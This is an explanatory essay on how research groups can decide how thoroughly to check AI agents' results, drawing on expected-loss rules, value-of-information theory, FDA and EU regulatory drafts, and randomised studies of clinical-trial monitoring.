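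In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit for $0.30, although a bad circuit cost only $30 to fix later. Testing would save money if more than 1% of circuits were bad, but only 0.015% were, so the company was wasting nearly $18 on each set of 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25 or correct a mistake later for $500. Checking would save money if more than one transaction in two thousand was wrong. One in a thousand was, so the store should have checked them all.

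The answer is to inspect every part or none because every part has the same chance of being bad and the same costs. This also requires a stable process, so even a factory that doesn't inspect parts for defects has to sample enough of them to know that quality hasn't changed. Papadakis, who worked in industrial inspection, examined several manufacturing cases and found that practice followed Deming's rule. In some of them, the process never became good enough to stop inspecting every part.

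AI reviewers can behave in much the same way. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes 540 sessions in which AI reviewers reviewed AI drafts of short financial briefs. The reviewers almost always checked either everything or nothing, and they switched between the two near the break-even point implied by the costs in the prompt. The experiment tested one reviewer model and gives no direct evidence about people. It suggests that a group should state the real costs when it asks an agent for a review, since the amount of checking may depend on them.

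### When expert hours run out

Even when a check satisfies the rule, there may be no expert free to do it. The group then has to rank checks by expected benefit per expert hour.

Suppose an expert's time costs $200 an hour, so the plot takes one hour to check, the drug target 10 and the dose 50. The benefit per hour is $24 for the plot, $1,260 for the target and $1,800 for the dose. If the expert has 100 hours for one dose, eight such targets and many plots, the best plan is to check the dose and five targets, for a total benefit of $153,000. Ranking by the chance of error would put the targets and plots ahead of the dose, and checking all eight targets and then 20 plots would bring a total benefit of only $101,280.

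In this example, an hour of the expert's time really costs $1,260, not $200, because each hour spent elsewhere leaves less time for a target. A check that brings in $500 an hour would be a poor use of that time, even though it passes the original rule.

Ranking checks by benefit per hour can go wrong when large checks don't fit in the time available. Suppose the expert had only 50 hours. A five-hour check worth $10,000, or $2,000 an hour, would rank above checking the dose. Doing it first would leave 45 hours, too few for the dose. The expert could then check four targets, for a total of $60,400, but checking the dose alone would have brought $90,000. Computer scientists call this the knapsack problem. If the list is short, a group can compare the combinations.

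Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested a ranking that multiplies an answer's chance of being wrong by its impact and by how easily a reviewer could fix it, then divides by the cost of review. They built 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims, and deliberately made half of them wrong. When only 144 answers could be reviewed, this ranking caught almost the same number of wrong answers as a ranking by chance of error alone. But it caught about 102 wrong answers that a reviewer could correct using the available evidence, compared with about 43 for the other ranking.

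But the ranking also left more of the wrong answers unreviewed, when weighted by severity, because it favoured wrong numbers, which are easy to correct, over overstated claims. In one run it left every answer that overstated a claim's scope unreviewed. Considering how easily an error can be fixed makes sense if the group needs a corrected answer, but a laboratory can avoid most of the loss from a bad drug target by not pursuing it. The test also used planted errors, weights chosen by the researchers, and no human reviewers.

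### How deep to check

The group can use the same comparison to decide how thoroughly to check a result, but it has to compare each level of checking with the level below it rather than with no check. Suppose the drug target belonged to a smaller project, with a possible loss of $50,000. A spot check that catches 60% of errors would cost $500 and bring a benefit of $3,150. A full independent check would cost $2,000 and bring $4,200, so it would be worthwhile if the only alternative were no check. But it adds only $1,050 of benefit over the spot check for another $1,500, so the group should stop at the spot check.

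*Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models a team in which each extra hour of review catches the same fraction of the remaining catchable errors. In this model, the best amount of review grows with the logarithm of the expected loss, which is the chance of error times the loss if an error occurs. Suppose the group could check the original $150,000 drug target in layers that cost $400 each and catch half of the remaining errors. The expected loss before any check is $15,750. The first layer removes $7,875 of it and the fifth removes $492, but the sixth would remove only $246, less than its cost, so the group should stop after five. If the loss were ten times larger, it should stop after eight.

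Real checks may become less efficient sooner than this. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) assumes in its model that early checking finds the obvious errors, while deeper checking requires recomputation, outside sources or a specialist.

Bartolucci and Vivo also show that a busy team can end up checking less when it should check more. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so an hour of review causes more total delay as the queue grows. In one of their calculations, as risky drafts became more common, the minimum chance of error that justified a review rose from about 11% to 33%. The reviewers would then pass a draft with a 30% chance of error unread. Their mathematical model uses no data from real teams and assumes that every missed error has the same expected loss. A group can guard against the problem by setting aside hours for its highest-stakes results, or by having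 its agents produce less.

### Checks that cannot change a decision

The rule assumes that someone would act differently if the check found an error. *Applied statistical decision theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) developed the underlying theory, in which the value of information is how much it is expected to improve a decision, so a check that could not change any decision is worth nothing.

Suppose a laboratory will pursue a drug target if blocking it slows tumour growth by at least 10%. An agent reports 40%, a figure that could plausibly be off by at most 15 percentage points. The laboratory would go ahead whatever a check found, so it has no reason to run one. If the agent had reported 12% with the same uncertainty, a check could change the decision and would be worth running. *Information Systems in Management Science*, a column on the economics of information, also gives an example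 in which the value of information did not follow from the uncertainty it removed.

The limit of 15 points has to cover every fault that could matter, including those, such as swapped codes, that can reverse a result. A check can also inform a different decision. By checking a random sample of unimportant plots, the group may learn how far to trust the agent that made them.

*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* (Jackson, Johnson and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two quantities. The expected value of perfect information is how much removing all uncertainty would be worth, and the expected value of sample information is how much a particular study would be worth. A study is worthwhile if its expected value exceeds its cost.

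For a single result, the first quantity is roughly the benefit of a check that never misses an error. It is $30 for the plot, $15,750 for the drug target and $100,000 for the dose. No real check can be worth more than that, so a group can rule out a $200 check of the plot without estimating how many errors it would catch.

### Reversibility and reuse

The loss L depends on whether the group can undo the decision. If the laboratory could abandon a bad drug target after spending $15,000 instead of $150,000, the benefit of the check would fall to $1,260, less than its $2,000 cost. A small pilot experiment before spending the rest of the money can therefore replace some checking. The group can't take back a dose that patients have already received, so the full loss applies.

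L also grows with the number of times people use a result. If 30 later analyses relied on the exploratory plot, and each would lose $2,000 if it were wrong, the benefit of checking it would rise from $24 to $720, well above the $200 cost. More users may also mean more chances for someone to notice the error, unless each assumes that another has checked. (A later section deals with results whose use changes after the first check.)

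Errors can also multiply when agents build on each other's results. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes systems that store proved statements for later proofs. If the checker is weak, false statements accumulate until they ruin the run.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) puts this effect into a formula. If a is the share of an agent's actions that nobody reviews, r the cost of reviewing one action and h the expected harm from one unreviewed action, the average cost per action is

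r × (1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa)

Here β measures how strongly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, the group should review everything when the harm h is greater than the review cost r, and nothing when h is smaller, as in Deming's rule. If errors spread, some review can be worthwhile even when h is smaller than r. In the book's example, the group should review about a fifth of the actions when h is about a third of r, and about 92% when h is 80% of r. If errors didn't spread, it should review none in either case.

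These shares depend on the value of β, which a group would have to estimate from its own errors. The formula also treats all actions alike. A group that has the agent's log can do better by first checking the results that many others depend on, such as a cleaned dataset or the baseline that ruined Trehan and Chopra's third project.

### Losses that are hard to price

The stakes of many results are hard to estimate. Nobody knows, for example, how much a false claim in basic biology will set back the researchers who build on it. According to the column on information economics, applying the theory to real situations is extremely difficult, if not impossible.

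A group doesn't need to name an exact loss. It can calculate the smallest loss that would justify the check, which is c divided by p × d × (1 − q). For the drug target this is about $24,000, so the group only has to judge whether a wrong target would cost more than that. The other numbers can be rough too. With a chance of error anywhere from 5% to 30%, the benefit would range from $4,200 to $25,200, still more than the check's $2,000 cost. When small changes in the estimates do change the answer, the expected costs of checking and not checking are close, so a wrong choice matters less.

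The group may not know which decisions a published estimate will inform. Jackson and colleagues suggest treating the choice of which number to report as the decision, and valuing further research by how much it would reduce the uncertainty around that number. This helps the group rank checks on the same estimate, but doesn't help it decide how to divide expert hours between estimates.

Lonkar recommends setting losses through a documented policy and fixing the limits before anyone sees the test results. Otherwise, a group short of time can lower its estimate of the loss until the check no longer seems necessary.

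### Rare catastrophes

The rule is least reliable when a very unlikely error could cause an enormous loss. Suppose an error would cost $1 billion, no later step would catch it, and a $5,000 check would catch it 90% of the time. If the chance of error is one in 100,000, the check is worth $9,000 and the group should do it, but if the chance is one in a million, the check is worth only $900 and the group should skip it. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in 100,000, the group would have to check about 300,000 similar results and find no errors.

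Because the rule uses averages, it also treats a hundred losses of $10,000 as equal to a single loss of $1 million. A laboratory can absorb the smaller losses, but the single large one might close it. Many people would also reject the idea that enough small savings can make up for deaths.

Lonkar requires the system to keep its rate of critical errors, such as a payment recorded as income, below a hard limit, and good performance elsewhere cannot make up for a failure. The test uses the upper end of the plausible range for the error rate, so a small sample without errors is not enough to pass. A research group could require a full independent check of every dose given to patients, whatever the estimated chance of error. Someone still has to decide which errors are critical, and a long list would use up the hours that the limits are meant to protect.

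### Harm to other people

A laboratory that counts only its own losses will check too little. If it would bear only 5% of the $10 million loss from a wrong dose, and patients and others the rest, a check with a total benefit of $90,000 would be worth only $4,500 to the laboratory. It would then decline to spend $10,000 on the check.

American negligence law has a well-known version of the rule that counts these losses to other people. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, a case about a sunken barge, Hand (1947) wrote that liability depends on whether the burden of a precaution is less than the probability of the injury times its size. Someone who skips an easy precaution may therefore have to pay for the harm to others. But the threat of liability gives a laboratory a reason to check only if injured people can trace the harm back to its error, which may be difficult when a wrong number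 has passed through several papers.

The same gap can arise inside an organisation. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* assigns separate payoffs to the worker who checks AI output and the institution that employs them, so the best amount of checking for one may not be best for the other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that even a careful reviewer has reason to skim when the harm from a missed defect feels remote. It cites five experiments from 2023 in which people engaged more with checking an AI's output when checking took less effort or the consequences of an error were more obvious.

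A group can reduce the problem if someone other than the checker estimates the loss and counts all the harm to patients, readers and later users. Whoever makes the estimate should also tell the checker what would happen if the result were wrong, because a statistician who receives only a spreadsheet may not know that one of its numbers will be used as a dose.

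## How do regulated industries match checking to risk?

Drug companies and medical device makers also have to choose what to check, and an inspector may later ask them to justify the choice. They rate the risk on a simple scale and match their testing, review and records to the rating. Their regulators don't expect them to quantify the harm from every possible error.

### Severity, probability and detectability

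Much of this practice goes back to *Quality Risk Management* (ICH Q9), a guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and drug companies agree on common standards. In Q9, risk combines the severity of a harm with its probability, and companies put more effort and paperwork into larger risks. Some methods add detectability, which is how easily someone would notice the problem. Severity, probability and detectability correspond to L, p and q in the expected-loss rule.

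A common method is to score severity, probability and detectability from 1 to 10, with higher detectability scores for problems that are harder to detect, and multiply the three scores. This can put risks in the wrong order. Someone might score the drug target from the last section 7, 7 and 7, and the trial dose 10, 4 and 5. The target then gets 343 points and the dose 200, although the expected loss from an unchecked dose is more than six times larger ($100,000 against $15,750). This happens because the ten-point scale compresses differences in severity. The dose scores 10 and the target 7, even though the loss from a wrong dose would be 67 times larger.

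Three recent documents on software and AI use a few broad classes instead of multiplying. Two concern drugs and draw directly on quality risk management. The third concerns medical devices and is based on the international standard ISO 13485, which also requires companies to match their controls to the risk.

### Software for making medical devices

The current US guidance for device makers is the FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software*, which replaced a September 2025 version on 3 February 2026. It covers software that companies use to make devices or manage their quality, including AI and data analysis tools, but not the software inside a device. Companies must by law validate the software it covers, which means showing that it is fit for its intended use. The guidance, which is not binding, is about how much work this validation should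 take.

A company starts by stating what it uses the software for. Email and accounting programs usually need no validation. The FDA recommends considering each function separately, because one product can have several uses. If staff type the times and temperatures of a curing process into a spreadsheet, it may be enough to assess the supplier and install the program properly. If they add a formula that calculates statistics to monitor the process, the company may also have to validate the formula.

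Next, the company identifies reasonably foreseeable failures, even unlikely ones, such as a power cut. A function poses a "high process risk" if its failure could cause a quality problem that foreseeably compromises safety. All other functions count as "not high". The FDA accepts that risk lies on a spectrum, and companies may use finer labels such as "intermediate", but the guidance defines only these two categories.

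Nobody has to estimate a function's chance of failure to classify it, which avoids the expected-loss rule's problem with rare catastrophes. But almost any error by an AI agent is foreseeable, so the agent's rating would depend almost entirely on how much harm an error could do and whether anyone would catch it before it did harm.

Two examples show how much a later check can matter. In both, a company's planning software automatically orders materials and delivers them to the right part of the factory. In one factory, a qualified person checks the materials before production staff use them and should reject any that were wrongly ordered or delivered, so the mistake should not compromise safety. The company rates the function as an intermediate risk, which counts as not high. It has already evaluated the supplier and configured the system, and it does whatever further testing suits that rating.

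In the other factory, the software does the same ordering and delivery but also checks the materials itself, and no qualified person looks at them first. A failure could put the wrong material into a device, so the company rates the function as a high process risk. The company has to match its testing to the harm a faulty device could do to a patient. It can count the work it has already done on its barcode scanners and material identification system, but it must complete the rest.

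The wrong material would do equal harm in both factories, but the rating differs because of the downstream check. The example includes no estimate of how often a qualified person misses a mix-up. In effect, the FDA treats q as close to 1. That may be reasonable when someone compares a delivery with an order. A scientist who reads an agent's conclusion usually has no correct answer to compare it with, so a research group should rely less on a later reader to catch errors.

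For high-risk functions, the FDA suggests scripted testing. Testers write down each step and its expected result in advance, then record what happened, and an independent person may approve the plan. For other functions, testers can explore the software freely or try to provoke faults that experience leads them to expect, then write a short summary. Both kinds of record include the intended use, the risk analysis, the problems found, the conclusion, and who did the testing and when.

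One sample record, about a page long, covers a spreadsheet for graphing data on faulty products. Separate inspections already stopped faulty products from leaving the factory, so the spreadsheet was not high risk. The tester created, read, updated and deleted analyses, and found that typing text into a number field caused an immediate error. The company added a rule that allows only numbers in that field, repeated the test and accepted the spreadsheet.

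The example closest to research is a commercial package for finding patterns in production data. The company rates three of its functions differently:

| Function | Possible result of a failure | High process risk? | Testing by the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting to databases and keeping the data intact | Wrong trends, so staff may miss a safety problem | Yes | Detailed scripted tests, repeated in various scenarios |
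| Running statistics and producing graphs and reports | Incomplete or inadequate reports | No | None beyond assessing the supplier and the installation |
| Help menu | Unlikely to affect safety | No | None beyond assessing the supplier and the installation |

The first two ratings are hard to reconcile. A bad database connection is dangerous because it could produce wrong trends, but so could a mistake in the statistics. The FDA rates the statistics as lower risk only because it assumes that nobody uses the reports to make decisions about quality. A research group that rated an agent's plots this way would have to make sure that nobody based decisions on them.

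The company also relies on the supplier's validation of the statistical functions. A supplier can show that its software calculates a test correctly, but not that a user chose the right test. In the hospital example, validated software would have treated four readings from one patient as independent if the agent had entered them that way.

### AI in decisions about drugs

In January 2025 the FDA proposed a scheme for AI models whose output supports decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out seven steps for a company that wants to use such a model:

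1. State the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what the model will do and what other evidence the company will use with it.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible for this use.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

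Model risk combines two ratings, model influence and decision consequence. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes to the answer compared with other evidence. Decision consequence is how bad the outcome would be if the answer were wrong. The FDA recommends considering both severity and probability when rating decision consequence, and mentions that some risk tools also include detectability.

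The company first rates the risk without considering the model's accuracy, and the rating then determines how much evidence of accuracy it needs. Research groups could use the same order. A group often doesn't know how likely an agent is to be wrong, but it can usually judge what depends on the answer and what other evidence it has, and then decide how much effort to put into finding out.

In one of the two worked examples, an AI system examines images of every vial filled with an injectable drug to check whether the volume is right. The decision consequence is high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But staff also measure the volume in a representative sample of vials before the manufacturer releases each batch. Because the model is not the only evidence, its influence is low and the overall model risk is medium.

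The other example has no such safeguard. A drug can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed under observation for 24 hours after a dose. In a new trial, an AI model's output alone would determine who is considered safe to go home. Both ratings are high, so the model risk is high.

The sample of vials can show that the AI system has failed across a whole batch, but it does little to catch the occasional bad vial that the system misses. If staff measured 20 vials and 10% of the batch were underfilled, they would have an 88% chance of finding at least one underfilled vial. If only one vial in a thousand were underfilled, the chance would be 2%. A research group that relies on a sample to justify lighter checking should ask which of these failures it is worried about.

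The scheme doesn't cover drug discovery. It also excludes uses such as drafting documents, as long as they don't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. So it wouldn't apply to an AI model used to choose a drug target, but it could apply to one that helped to set a trial dose.

The document is still a draft, and in mid-2026 the FDA's website still labeled it "Not for implementation". The agency based it partly on its experience with more than 300 submissions that had AI components, according to its notice in the Federal Register, and accepted comments until April 2025. Al-Faruque (2025) reported in *Stakeholders seek clarity in FDA's AI in regulatory decision-making draft guidance* that commenters asked for more guidance on generative AI and on how to divide responsibility between drug companies and their AI suppliers.

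It's not clear when the FDA will finalize the draft. The agency's commissioner and chief AI officer have left, and Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft names as a contact, told Bilodeau (2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*) that it was now unclear who led AI work across the agency. The acting commissioner says AI remains a top priority. In July 2026 the FDA's drug centre added another document to its plans for the year, a supplement on software assurance for AI in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. The centre doesn't have to follow those plans (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

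### Europe's draft rules for making medicines

The European Union's draft is stricter about which AI a company can use. A working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency wrote it with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of national inspectorates, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*. It would become PIC/S's *Annex 22* to the rules on good manufacturing practice. It applies to "critical" uses of AI, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

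For critical uses, the draft allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. This rules out large language models and other generative AI. Companies could use them for non-critical work, but a qualified person would have to make sure the outputs were suitable.

Before a permitted model is tested, a specialist in the manufacturing process sets the standard it must meet. A paragraph headed "No decrease" requires this standard to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. If human inspectors now catch 97% of cracked vials, a model that catches 95% would fail. The company therefore has to know how well its inspectors perform before it can replace them.

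The draft also allows for cases in which the model should not give an answer. If its confidence score is very low, the company should consider having it mark the item "undecided" instead of making an unreliable classification. The company would then need a person or another test to settle those items. (A later section covers how far confidence scores can identify errors.)

Under paragraph 10.5, a company may test a model less thoroughly if the model advises a human operator who makes the final decision, but it must then keep records of the operator's work. The operator may have to review or test every output, depending on how critical the process is and how much the company has tested the model. Under paragraph 3.3, the company must also monitor the operator's training and consistency, as it would for any other manual process. Human review replaces some of the testing, so the company needs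 evidence that the review works.

Reviewing every output can still miss errors that affect a whole group of results. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes such a case in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026). A drug company used an AI tool to rate the seriousness of manufacturing incidents, and its quality team approved every rating. A later review compared several months of ratings by site and found that none of the incidents at one site had been rated high-risk.

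The developers had trained the tool on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. The tool looked for words such as "sterile" and, when it didn't find them, gave low or medium ratings to some incidents that should have been rated high. Each rating had looked plausible to the person who approved it. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a new site.

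This is one case from a consultant's own work, so it can't show how common the problem is, but it shows that a group needs to compare results with each other as well as check them one at a time. Other paragraphs in the PIC/S draft address the same weakness. They would have companies divide test data into relevant subgroups, such as sites, with enough examples in each to measure performance, and later monitor whether the model was receiving unfamiliar kinds of input.

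The regulators may drop or soften the exclusion of language models. EMA is reassessing it, according to a trade news item, GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* (2026). The regulators' consultation ran from July to October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. The responses suggested support for allowing generative AI and language models in medicine manufacturing, according to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice multistakeholder workshop* (2026). EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists how to regulate adaptive and probabilistic models as the first main topic of the workshop, held on 30 June and 1 July.

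Removing the exclusion would not make language models acceptable under the other paragraphs. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, identifies three conflicts. A company must prove that the developers did not train the model on the test data, but it usually doesn't know what a language model's training data contained. It must examine the reasons for the model's decisions, but a language model may produce its explanation after making the decision. A language model's probabilities also don't measure whether a statement is true.

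In February 2026 EMA expected to finish the annex by the end of the year. According to minutes of a June meeting (EMA, 2026), publication was moved to early 2027. Pharmaceutical Online reported that the annex was still a consultation draft in early November, so its wording may change.

### What carries over to research

The most useful idea for a research group is to rate the risk of each use of a result, rather than the tool that produced it. An agent's estimate of a drug's effect might need only a spot check if the group uses it to choose its next experiment, but a full independent check if the group uses it to set a dose. A group that rated only the agent would check the estimate equally thoroughly for both uses.

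The group can also borrow the rule that a later human check lowers the rating, but only if it can name who will do the check and what they will compare the result with. "The reviewers will look at it" is not enough. The biologist passed over the first cell outlines because others were expected to scrutinise them, but nobody had arranged for that to happen.

The "No decrease" standard is harder to apply. Most published computational results are never rerun, so few groups can know how often their own analyses are wrong. A group could find out by having a second statistician redo some old analyses, but this would use the expert time it is trying to save.

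Even a group that knows its error rate should not rely on this standard alone, because agents increase the number of results. If a hospital's statisticians complete 20 analyses a year and get 5% wrong, that is one wrong analysis. An agent that completes 1,000 analyses a year at the same error rate would meet the standard but produce 50 wrong ones. If people act on all the results, the group needs a lower error rate or more checking to keep the total harm from rising.

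The larger difficulty is that these rules mostly concern a fixed system with a stated use. The vial inspection system performs the same check on every vial, so its manufacturer can test it once and rely on the test for a long time. A research agent may work on a different question every day, and its developer may replace the underlying model several times a year. Under the PIC/S draft, the company would have to consider retesting after every change to the model and fully justify any decision not to.

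Whether testing is worthwhile depends on how many similar results the group will produce before the next change. Suppose it takes 100 hours to test an agent on one type of analysis, and the group can then cut its checks from four hours per result to half an hour. The testing saves more time than it took once the group has produced 29 results. If the developer replaces the model after 20, the group will have saved only 70 hours, and checking every result in full would have taken less time overall.

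There may be no relevant test for a new kind of question, so a research group that followed paragraph 10.5 strictly might need a person to review every output. That would be far too much work for the single expert in the first section, whose group produced 200 results a week. Such a group has to ask its agents for fewer results, or accept more risk on the less important ones than a drug manufacturer could for a critical process.

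The problem is smaller if the group divides the agent's work into functions, as the FDA does with a spreadsheet. In the hospital example, every study involves handling missing-sample codes and joining lists from different clinics. The group can test these functions on invented data with known answers and repeat the tests whenever the model changes. It should also watch for unfamiliar inputs, such as a new clinic that records missing samples as 888. The choice of statistical test and the wording of the conclusion depend on the question, so a person has to check them each time.

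A group can also copy the short written record. For the hospital analysis, it might state that the result will help decide whether to propose a trial, that a wrong answer would waste about three months, and that the trial's statistician will reanalyse the raw data before any patient takes part. The group might therefore spot-check the joined data and the statistical test. If a colleague later wants to use the same number in a treatment guideline, the record will show that nobody checked it for that purpose.

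## What happened when medicine checked low-risk items less?

Checking lower-risk items less is reasonable in theory. Testing whether it lets more errors through requires comparing lighter checking with heavier checking and counting the errors each misses. Researchers have made this comparison for clinical trials and breast screening. Laboratories that examine cervical smears and blood samples also check many results lightly, but an established practice is weaker evidence than a comparison.

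| Practice | What people sort | Signal | Least checking an item can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring clinical trials | Trials, and the hospitals in them | A risk rating, then problems at the hospital | One visit, with key data checked for a fifth of patients |
| Re-reading cervical smears | Slides that looked negative | Chance, plus the patient's known risk | No second reading |
| Releasing laboratory results | Single test results | Rules about the value and the sample | An automated check only |
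| Reading mammograms | X-ray images from screening | An AI risk score | One radiologist instead of two |

### Fewer visits to trial hospitals

In a large clinical trial, staff at many hospitals copy data from patients' records into a shared database. The organisation that runs the trial sends monitors to compare the database with the records, a task known as source data verification. Monitors also check that patients gave consent and were eligible. Estimates of source data verification's share of a trial's cost range from 25% to 40%, according to *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* (Hamidi, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2024).

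In *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring*, Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues (2017) tested whether monitors could do less. Their study, ADAMON, covered 213 hospitals in 11 academic trials and randomly assigned the hospitals within each trial to extensive or risk-adapted monitoring.

They first rated each trial's risk by asking how dangerous the treatment was compared with standard care, whether there were other warning signs, and whether the trial's procedures were simple and reliable. They left out high-risk trials, because monitors would have checked those almost as heavily under either approach. Eight of the 11 trials were intermediate risk and three were low risk.

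Under extensive monitoring, monitors compared all the data for every patient with the records. Under risk-adapted monitoring, they visited each hospital in a low-risk trial once. They confirmed that every patient recruited so far existed and had consented, but checked other key data for as few as 20% of them. In an intermediate-risk trial, they visited each hospital after its first one or two patients had joined and rated the hospital itself. If it had noticeable problems, they then visited at least three times a year and checked at least half its patients. Otherwise, they visited about once a year and checked at least 20%. At each hospital, they also checked everything for one patient to catch systematic errors.

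Independent auditors then reviewed the files of 1,618 patients without knowing how each hospital had been monitored. They looked for major violations in five areas: consent, eligibility, treatment, measurement of the trial's outcome and reporting of serious adverse events. They counted only violations that the monitors had not already corrected.

The auditors found at least one major problem in 64.2% of patients under extensive monitoring and 59.2% under risk-adapted monitoring. After adjustment for differences between trials and hospitals, the gap was close to zero. At the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval, the benefit of extensive monitoring was 8.2 percentage points. Extensive monitoring took 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as many hours on site.

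Both groups had far more problems than expected. Brosteanu and colleagues had predicted problems in 5% to 10% of patients, but the rate in individual trials ranged from 18% to 99%. Some problems were formal, such as the 180 of 292 consent findings that were about how the patient had dated the signature. Many others came from complicated trial rules, and in 227 cases staff had ignored a rule for changing the treatment. Monitors got 69% of the consent problems they reported fixed by the time of the audit. But neither approach seemed to prevent new problems, and patients who joined a trial later at a given hospital did not consistently have fewer problems than those who joined earlier. The two approaches were about equal partly because neither could fix flaws in a trial's design.

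The overall result also obscures a difference in one of the most important errors, failing to report a serious adverse event, which was more common under risk-adapted monitoring. Auditors found 290 serious adverse events that hospitals had reported late or not at all. Hospitals had never reported 23 of the 128 events under extensive monitoring, compared with 50 of the 162 under risk-adapted monitoring. Those are about 3 and 6 unreported events per 100 audited patients, respectively. This comparison doesn't adjust for differences between hospitals, so it is only a warning, but it has a plausible explanation. An unreported event isn't in the database, so monitors have to read the patient's record to find it, and they read fewer records under risk-adapted monitoring.

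Checking fewer patients' records was enough to estimate how often things went wrong at the hospitals. Monitors found problems in 62.0% of the 735 patients they checked in every area under extensive monitoring, and in 64.1% of the 306 they checked under risk-adapted monitoring. However, they could not correct errors in files they did not open.

### A second trial and a pooled estimate

A similar French study, OPTIMON, was less reassuring. Klatte (2022) reports its results as part of a review of monitoring experiments in *Development and assessment of evidence-based strategies towards increased feasibility and transparency*. The OPTIMON team rated 22 medical studies on a four-level risk scale and randomly assigned 83 hospitals to full or risk-adapted monitoring. They could analyse 759 patients at 68 of the hospitals.

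Major problems remained in 40% of patients under risk-adapted monitoring and 34% under full monitoring. The team had decided in advance to accept risk-adapted monitoring if they could rule out a relative difference of more than 11%. They estimated a relative difference of 8% in favour of full monitoring, but the data were compatible with a difference of up to 22%, so risk-adapted monitoring did not meet the criterion. Full monitoring cost 3.4 times as much in travel and monitors' time.

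The results for each kind of error are more useful than the total. Eligibility problems remained in 12% of patients under risk-adapted monitoring, where monitors read less, compared with 6% under full monitoring. Klatte suggests that this is because confirming eligibility usually requires extensive comparison with the patient's records. Consent problems were less common under risk-adapted monitoring, at 7% compared with 10%. Staff in that group checked signed consent forms remotely, without waiting for a visit, and this low-effort check for one important fault did better than a general inspection.

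Cochrane, which published the same review, summarises it in *New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, combining the results of ADAMON and OPTIMON. Patients under risk-adapted monitoring were 1.03 times as likely to have a major problem left uncorrected (95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). Cochrane is moderately certain that risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior. The central estimate supports that conclusion, but the interval also includes a third more patients with major problems, and according to the full review, formally demonstrating non-inferiority would need more studies.

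The review also covers START, a large international HIV trial in which every hospital already had central data checks and checks by its own staff. The researchers added yearly visits by outside monitors to randomly chosen hospitals. Major problems were found in 6.4% of patients at the visited hospitals and 3.8% at the others. The visits cost just over $2 million, or roughly $35,000 to $40,000 for each additional patient in whom they revealed a problem. According to Cochrane, none of the problems that would have been missed without the visits seriously affected patients' safety or the validity of the results. Most concerned consent paperwork, but here too eligibility stood out, with 12 violations found at the visited hospitals and one at the rest.

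Checking less can also create more work for other people. In a French experiment on six trials, monitors verified only the key data, which took 140 hours instead of 317. The data they skipped contained more inconsistencies, and data managers raised 587 additional queries with the hospitals, which took an estimated 294 hours. Overall, the lighter method cost about €3,000 more. A research group that measures only the time its checkers save could overlook this extra work.

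### How rarely full verification changed the data

TransCelerate, an association of drug companies, instead counted how often source data verification led to a correction. In *Evaluating Source Data Verification as a Quality Control Measure in Clinical Trials*, Sheetz, Wilson and colleagues analysed 1,168 completed studies and found that hospital staff had changed only 3.7% of the data, for any reason, after first entering it. In a typical study, source data verification led to changes in 1.1% of the data.

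Other trials have similar figures. In a COVID-19 platform trial, checkers reviewed 340,532 data fields after the treatment groups had closed and found errors in 0.36% of them, according to *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*.

These percentages cover only entries already in the database. Sheetz and colleagues also looked for adverse events that staff added just after a monitor's visit. In a typical study, staff recorded 7.5% of all adverse events within a day of a visit and 11.8% within a week. For serious events, the figures were 1.7% and 3.6%. Staff would have added some of these events anyway, so the figures are closer to an upper limit on the visits' effect than to a measure of it. Even so, verification may do more good by revealing missing events than by correcting existing data.

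A cancer trial called ICON6 had the same pattern. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* describes a quality check of 7,686 key data points that found 36 errors, or 0.47%. Thirty of the errors were in the reporting of serious adverse events, and they amounted to 5% of those events. An average over the whole database would have understated the error rate in the trial's weakest area by a factor of about ten.

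Drug companies have a financial interest in concluding that they can verify less, and several members of the TransCelerate team worked for them or for Medidata, which sells software for running trials. A low correction rate also doesn't prove that the data were right, because the monitors may have overlooked errors. Hamidi and colleagues reviewed 28 articles on the quality of source data verification and found none that measured what share of the errors it catches.

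There are signs that the share is well below 100%. *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial* (Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues, 2012) compared one trial's results with and without full verification. According to Sheetz and colleagues, the corrections did not change the trial's main conclusions, but full verification also missed four ineligible patients.

Hamidi and colleagues suggest that this could explain why lighter monitoring seemed no worse in the randomised comparisons. If a full check catches few errors, halving it misses few additional errors, but most errors go uncaught either way. A research group that finds no difference between its full checks and its spot checks should therefore ask whether the full checks were effective before concluding that spot checks are enough.

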